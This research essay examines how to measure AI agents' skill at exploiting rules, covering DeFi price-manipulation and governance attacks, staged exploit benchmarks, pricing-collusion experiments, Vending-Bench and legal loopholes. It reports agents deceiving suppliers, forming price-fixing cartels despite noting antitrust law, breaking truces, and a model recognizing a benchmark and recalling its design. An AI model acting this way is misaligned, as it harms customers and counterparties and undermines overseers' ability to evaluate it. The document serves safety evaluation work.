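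The guarantee covers only the additional loss that access to other contracts makes possible. A contract that gives all its money to anyone who asks would pass the test, because it would lose the same amount without them. Two services that each pass can also fail when considered together.

The proofs also assume that tokens have fixed outside prices, and they leave out other people's pending transactions, which attackers sometimes exploit by trading just before and after them. Some results assume that a contract calls only contracts created before it, which rules out circular calls. An attack that freezes money inside a contract doesn't count as a loss. The worked examples use simplified contracts, so a developer would have to check that the real code behaves the same way.

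In a proof that a protocol is safe from price manipulation, the most important assumption is that an attacker can't influence the price the protocol relies on. At Mango Markets, a proof with that assumption would have missed the weakness Eisenberg used, which was that he could move the reported price.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

For services that are already running, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders. The comparison of detectors isn't enough to confirm this, because its language models are much older than the ones that produced the best attack results. Claude Mythos Preview, which exploited Makina without a hint, could presumably also help a developer look for similar weaknesses.

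Developers have some advantages before launch. They can run the same agents an attacker would use, with no rival searching the same code and no customers' money at risk. They also know what each price is supposed to represent, which an attacker has to work out. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness in one of many services, while a developer has to worry about every weakness in their own service, including any the agent misses.

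Repairs also tend to be harder for design flaws than for bugs. A missing permission check needs a short patch that honest users won't notice, but a lender that relies on a pool's latest price needs a new rule, such as using an average or an outside price. Each option has drawbacks. An agent can help compare the options, but the people who run the service have to decide which drawbacks to accept. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* combines a search for four patterns of weakness with price smoothing and emergency halts, so that a service has some protection even if the search misses something. Such protection is easiest to add before launch.

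On the other hand, a good rule can stop a whole class of attacks. Vote snapshots stop flash-loan takeovers no matter how capable the attacker's AI is, and any DAO can easily adopt them. If Immunefi is right that better oracles explain much of the fall in flash-loan losses, defenders have already made large gains this way, mostly before capable AI agents existed.

Some running services use contracts that nobody can change, so they can't switch to a better rule. If a DAO has to approve the repair, anyone can read the proposed code before it takes effect, and an attacker could use an AI agent to work out which weakness it is meant to fix.

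## What would a sound test of strategic exploitation ability measure?

Strategic exploitation ability is the ability to find unintended ways to profit from a rule system when other parties can react. No existing test covers the whole definition. In tests on a forked blockchain, an agent has to make a profit, in some cases from rules that work as written, but nobody reacts to what it does. In experiments where AI agents set prices against each other, rivals react, but an agent that earns a lot may just be a good seller.

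A sound test also has to separate skill at exploiting rules from general competence. A model that programs well and keeps track of long tasks will probably do better at almost any task, including theft, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at exploiting rules.

### Separate scores for separate stages

It is hard to tell from an agent's final profit why it succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines, identifies this problem in business simulations in general. The same problem applies to simulated theft.

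Judging profit is part of planning, but it deserves a score of its own. Let *s*, *p*, *v* and *e* be the agent's chances of spotting the weakness, planning the attack, judging its profit and carrying it out, each given that it got the earlier stages right. Its chance of success is then:

*s* × *p* × *v* × *e*

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every stage except judging profit, where it has a 20% chance. It will succeed overall about 15% of the time, and so will an agent that has a 20% chance of carrying out a plan and a 90% chance at every other stage. A pass-or-fail benchmark would give them the same score, although the first has poor financial judgement and the second makes too many programming errors.

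A tester can measure each stage separately by giving agents the right answers to the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues already do this in part. They name the flaw in their exploitation task, but combine everything after that into one score. A fuller test would also give some agents a finished plan and ask them to work out its profit, and give others both the plan and the profit figure and ask them only to carry it out. The gaps between these scores would show where an agent fails.

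The profit estimate would be easy to score. The agent would name a figure before running anything, and the tester would compare it with the best known result. An agent that predicted $5,000 for an attack worth $1 million would be wrong by a factor of 200. Some of the plans would have to lose money, or an agent could call every plan profitable and always be right. The spotting task would also need some contracts with no known weakness, so that false alarms lower the score.

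Software security already has a test that scores attacks in stages, ExploitBench, by Cheng and colleagues. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and a program checks for 16 achievements on the way to full control. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward got further. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in the standard set-up. A test that counted only full control would have scored all the others at zero and hidden how far each one got.

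Partial progress is harder to score in price attacks than in browser exploits. Partial control of a browser is a real achievement that a program can verify. But a nearly correct price attack usually loses money, so the balances look the same as if the agent had understood nothing. A person or another model would have to judge the agent's plan, and that judge would sometimes be wrong.

A sound test should also check which weakness the agent used. ExploitGym, a test on 898 software flaws, counts an attack as a full success only if a model judge decides that it used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the target in 226 tasks but met that standard in only 157, so in 69 tasks it got in some other way. Opus 4.6 captured the target in 36 tasks and met the standard in 15. A test of economic exploits needs the same check, because an agent could rob a badly designed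 lender through a software bug, such as a missing permission check, without finding the flaw in the lender's economic design.

### Cases the agent hasn't read about

Park and Gleason's agent found the real attacks in a list of later transactions, so a sound test has to block access to such records. It also has to use attacks from after the model's training cutoff. Because each new model has a later cutoff, a fixed set of cases gets easier over time even if models don't get better at finding exploits.

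A simulated market contains no past incidents to remember, but a model can remember the simulation itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, covers a run of Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled from a published paper that every product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly, and it finished 12th.

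Some of its suspicions were correct, because the test's description does mention dishonest suppliers. It is unclear whether suspicion caused the timid ordering, but if it did, recognizing a test can lower a score as well as raise it. An agent could also profit just by remembering how simulated customers respond to prices, without any skill that would carry over to a real market.

### Thresholds and dollar totals

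In Park and Gleason's experiment, the agent gave up sooner when it had a higher profit target, so the target changed its behaviour as well as its score. A tester can avoid this by giving the agent the same goal in every case, recording what it earned, and applying several thresholds afterwards. The tester could then report how often the agent earned more than $100, more than $10,000, and more than half of what the real attacker took.

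The average share of each contract's money that an agent takes is a better guide to skill than the total dollars, because one large contract can dominate the total. Suppose a test has ten contracts, one holding $10 million and the others $50,000 each. An agent that can exploit only the large contract takes $10 million, while an agent that can exploit only the nine small ones takes $450,000. The first agent scores about 22 times higher by total dollars, but its average share is 10%, compared with 90% for the second.

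Mythos Preview led in total revenue by $15 million on SCONE-bench's 12 thefts from 2026. Cheng and colleagues attribute this lead largely to its being the only model that exploited every contract. But Makina, the one contract that only Mythos Preview could exploit, lost $5.1 million in the real theft. Either the model took far more from Makina than the thief did, or most of the lead came from other contracts.

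The published error range for these totals doesn't settle the matter either. Cheng and colleagues calculated it by resampling the pairs of models and revenues, so it reflects which models they tested. It doesn't account for chance in which 12 contracts thieves robbed, and one more large contract could change the totals a good deal.

### What a frozen market leaves out

Better scoring can fix all of these problems, but it can't make traders, voters or rivals respond on a forked chain.

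This hardly matters for an atomic attack, but it matters a great deal for what Werner and colleagues call economic exploits. A formula makes the difference exact. Let *G* be what an attacker gains if nobody interferes in time, *C* the loss if somebody does, and *q* the chance that nobody does. The attack pays on average if:

*q* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

When failure is free, *C* is zero and any chance of success is good enough, so the attacker never has to work out *q*.

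The expected profit from a governance takeover depends heavily on *q*, its chance of success. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $7.5 million on votes and made at least $2.5 million from the treasury. If members had voted the proposal down and the attacker had sold the tokens at a 20% loss, the attacker would have lost $1.5 million. At those amounts, the takeover is worth trying only if *q* is above 37.5%. To estimate *q*, the attacker has to know how many members read proposals, who might organize a defence, and how suspicious a large purchase would look. On a forked chain nobody votes against the proposal, so *q* is always 1, even for a careless plan.

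The frozen market can make attacks look easier or harder than they really are. Smart contracts can't start transactions by themselves, and Werner and colleagues explain that many services pay outsiders, called keepers, to do routine jobs such as closing unsafe loans. No keepers run on an ordinary forked chain, so a slow attack that a keeper would have interrupted will succeed there. An attack that needs a keeper or an ordinary buyer to act will fail, even if it would have worked in reality.

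A tester could restore part of this by running programs that trade away price differences or close unsafe loans, because real bots do those jobs in fairly predictable ways. Voters and rival attackers are much harder to imitate.

### Rivals that set prices

The best evidence that language models can reason about how others will react comes from pricing experiments. The early reference point is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and gave no hint that it should cooperate with its rival or that the rival was a computer.

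The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. With both prompts, prices ended up above the competitive level, where neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. With the prompt that stressed profit and didn't mention undercutting, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. The result also holds with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the paper, from August 2026.

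Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up by rewinding the simulation, replacing an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting it choose again. Across about 3,000 combinations of sentence, run, agent and period, the agents set substantially higher prices, so the written reasoning about the rival's reaction affected the price. The same method could test an agent that plans a takeover. If its plan stays the same after researchers write in its notes that every member is watching, it isn't taking the members into account.

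It is unclear whether high prices count as exploitation. The agents set prices, as sellers ordinarily do, and didn't need to find a gap in the market's rules. Fish and colleagues cite research on human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the gains from undercutting. On that evidence, avoiding a price war looks like ordinary business competence, even though customers pay more as a result.

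The result also depends on who else is in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by prompting them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods. They also tried Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error.

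| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program (still learning) | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program (frozen) | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
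| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The price rise in markets with a patient agent therefore ranges from 2% to 36%, so no single figure in the table measures that agent's ability. A test would have to have each agent play a fixed panel of opponents and report the results against each one, roughly as chess players get ratings from many games.

As a control before the main experiment, Keppo and colleagues checked that the agents could find the best price for a monopolist and the competitive price in a one-off game, and the agents came within 5% of both. An agent that fails such a check has trouble with basic pricing, so its later results would be weak evidence about its strategic ability.

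Profiting at a rival's expense doesn't prove that an agent reasoned about the rival. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Conventional learning programs usually push prices close to cost there, though some need millions of periods. Language-model agents earned more than these programs by adapting faster, but most of the advantage disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

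For one set-up, the researchers wrote a simple rule to stand in for the language model. The rule keeps most of its previous pricing habits, favours recently profitable prices, and tries only a few higher ones. It explained both the agent's undercutting of slow learners and its behaviour against copies of itself. The rule has no model of the opponent's thinking, so behaviour that looks shrewd can come from a basic search. A sound test should include simple rules like this one as competitors, and an agent should get credit for strategy only to the extent that it beats them.

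The set-up around the model also affected prices. Agents that saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and periodically chose a range of prices drifted toward competition. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two designs, one agent sometimes set a high price that the other learned to undercut slightly, and both prices could stay above cost. An evaluator who tested only one design and assumed the other behaved the same way would have been wrong.

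### Simulated business

Business simulations come closer to a full economy because running a shop involves suppliers and customers as well as rivals. The best known, *Vending-Bench* (2025), was designed to measure whether an agent can stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over a long period, which is ordinary competence.

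However, what the agents do is often closer to exploitation than what the score measures. In September 2026, Andon Labs, which builds these tests, ran three new models and reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. None colluded on prices. Their average balances were $9,235 for Opus 5.5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol.

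All three cheated, but their balances differed by more than $5,000, so willingness to cheat can't explain the gap. The balances don't separate money gained by deception from money earned through good stock and sensible prices. To measure exploitation, the evaluator would have to trace each gain to the action that produced it, or rerun the year with suppliers who can't be fooled and see how far the balance falls.

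In the arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, so each faces rivals that can respond. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In other simulations that the company keeps private, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

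Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces it had agreed to, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved toward price-fixing anyway. Breaking a truce at the right moment requires a guess about how the rival will respond, and no forked-chain test requires such a guess. But the number of broken truces doesn't show whether Opus 5 guessed well. Judging that would require knowing how much it earned from each breach and how much it lost to retaliation.

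These findings also don't separate ability from willingness. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, showed none of their deceptive behaviour, and earned less. It may have been less capable of such tactics, or equally capable but less inclined to use them. Someone worried about criminal misuse needs to know what a model can do when asked, while a company that lets a model run its shop needs to know what it does unasked. An agent that declines to fix prices gives no evidence about its ability to do so.

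### What simulations can't reproduce

A simulated market whose participants react to the agent would let a tester see whether it foresees resistance, hides its intentions when that helps, and gives up when it is unlikely to succeed. But this realism makes results harder to repeat. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models play the suppliers in the Vending-Bench tests, so the same decisions can lead to different results, and that simulations with fixed rules are repeatable but usually leave out negotiation. It tries to combine a negotiating supplier with repeatable costs.

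On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, the margins for the top five models are roughly $1,000 to $2,100, and Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 differed by about $1,300. With five or six runs per model, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Scripted opponents create a subtler risk that an agent will exploit the test itself. For example, it may discover that a simulated supplier always accepts the third offer, and profit heavily from it. In a way, this is real evidence of the ability, because the agent has found an unintended and profitable use of a rule system. But it predicts little about how the agent would deal with people who learn from being cheated.

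Simulated people also have nothing at stake and don't sue. A tester simulating the members of Compound's DAO would have to guess how tired, busy or overconfident they were. Trials with real customers avoid this guesswork, and their early results are much less impressive than the simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and try to run them at a real profit. A business offering same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and one with a Santa theme had made four sales and lost $177. Starting a business is harder than stocking a machine, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two settings, but it is a reason not to treat simulated profits as forecasts.

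### Loopholes in law

Law is the obvious place to look for the same skill outside finance, since a loophole is a use of the rules that the drafters didn't intend. *Human Indignity* (2018) had already imagined a superintelligent system that finds "zero-day law exploits" and faults in smart contracts. (A zero-day is a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.)

Sadler and Sherburn (2025) reported the first systematic test in *Legal Zero-Days*. They define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that comes from outside the legal system, takes effect at once, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or longer to repair. Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members turned out to hold a second citizenship without having realized what the law meant for them. The deputy prime minister had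 to leave office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

For the test, lawyers took existing acts and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. In one puzzle they narrowed some definitions, so that the act no longer covered conduct that should be illegal. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The model received both versions of the act and had to find the flaw and explain why it mattered, without web access. An AI judge compared its answer with the lawyer's.

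Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 10%, OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The models had both versions, so they could in principle have found every change by comparing the two. They probably struggled to see what a change would do. An agent could likewise notice a pool's price in a lender's code without working out what someone could gain from moving it.

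The numbers are too imprecise to support much more than that. Gemini's score has a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points either way, and the ranges for all six models include zero, so they don't support Sadler and Sherburn's claim that the test distinguishes between models. The percentages are consistent with a set of only nine puzzles, each attempted 10 or 30 times, and repeating the puzzles would not make up for having so few. Sadler and Sherburn also write that the models fell far short of human experts, but they give no human scores. All six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones could do much better.

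Each puzzle has one correct answer, so a model that found a different, genuine flaw would get no credit, a weakness that economic tests share. The lawyers did shorten the acts to fit the models' limits, which removed many passages that could have contained such a flaw.

The puzzles test whether a model can spot a flaw and, to some extent, understand its consequences. The model plays a reviewer for the office that drafts Australia's laws, so it doesn't have to profit from the flaw or deal with anyone who objects. The definition of a legal zero-day also excludes flaws that need a court case or an official's decision to take effect, which makes it rather like an atomic transaction. Most people who exploit loopholes have to predict how others will respond. Someone with a tax scheme, for example, has to guess whether the authorities will notice, how a judge will read the purpose of the law, and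 how soon parliament will change it.

### Does the skill carry over?

Nobody appears to have tested the same agents on smart contracts, law and pricing in a way that would measure strategic exploitation ability. The published studies use different models from different years and measure different things. Sadler and Sherburn's test mainly measures how well agents spot legal flaws, the pricing experiments measure how agents react to rivals' prices, and Vending-Bench mostly measures how well agents stay organized.

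Each exploitation test would need a matching test of ordinary competence in the same field, because newer models tend to be better at most tasks and their scores on all three exploitation tests would rise together anyway. For contracts, the agent could explain how a sound lending service works. For law, it could answer questions about an unaltered act, and for pricing it could find the best price with no rival present, as in the control that Keppo and colleagues ran. If agents that find more loopholes than their legal knowledge predicts also find more price attacks than their knowledge of contracts predicts, that would be good evidence of a general skill. If not, the scores on smart contracts should worry people who run smart contracts, but would be of little use to lawmakers.

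Skill at exploiting smart contracts will probably transfer only partly to law and markets. An agent testing an exploit on a smart contract gets an exact result within seconds and can try again without penalty. In law and markets, results are slow and ambiguous, and other participants remember who tried what. An agent that succeeds through many quick trials would lose its main advantage there, while one that understands why people follow or enforce a rule would keep its advantage. Counting the failed attempts before each success, and penalizing them in the score, would help distinguish these agents.

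### Safety frameworks

No developer's safety framework or government evaluator appears to measure strategic exploitation separately from hacking. Sadler and Sherburn list the usual categories of dangerous capability as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale misinformation, faster AI development and autonomous power-seeking. This list doesn't include exploiting the rules of markets and institutions, and Sadler and Sherburn warn that a fixed list leaves blind spots.

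Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 takes a similar approach. Its risk evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research, alignment and cyberattacks, and the named cyber benchmarks involve browsers and other conventional software. Anthropic evaluates business skill with Vending-Bench, one of the professional tasks in the capabilities chapter, and reports outside testing of conduct by Andon Labs in the alignment chapter. It has no separate category for how well a model could exploit an economic or legal system if asked.

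The closest government step seems to be the UK AI Security Institute's funding for the work on legal zero-days. That is a smaller commitment than adding the study's puzzles to the institute's own tests of new models, and there is no public sign that the institute has done so.
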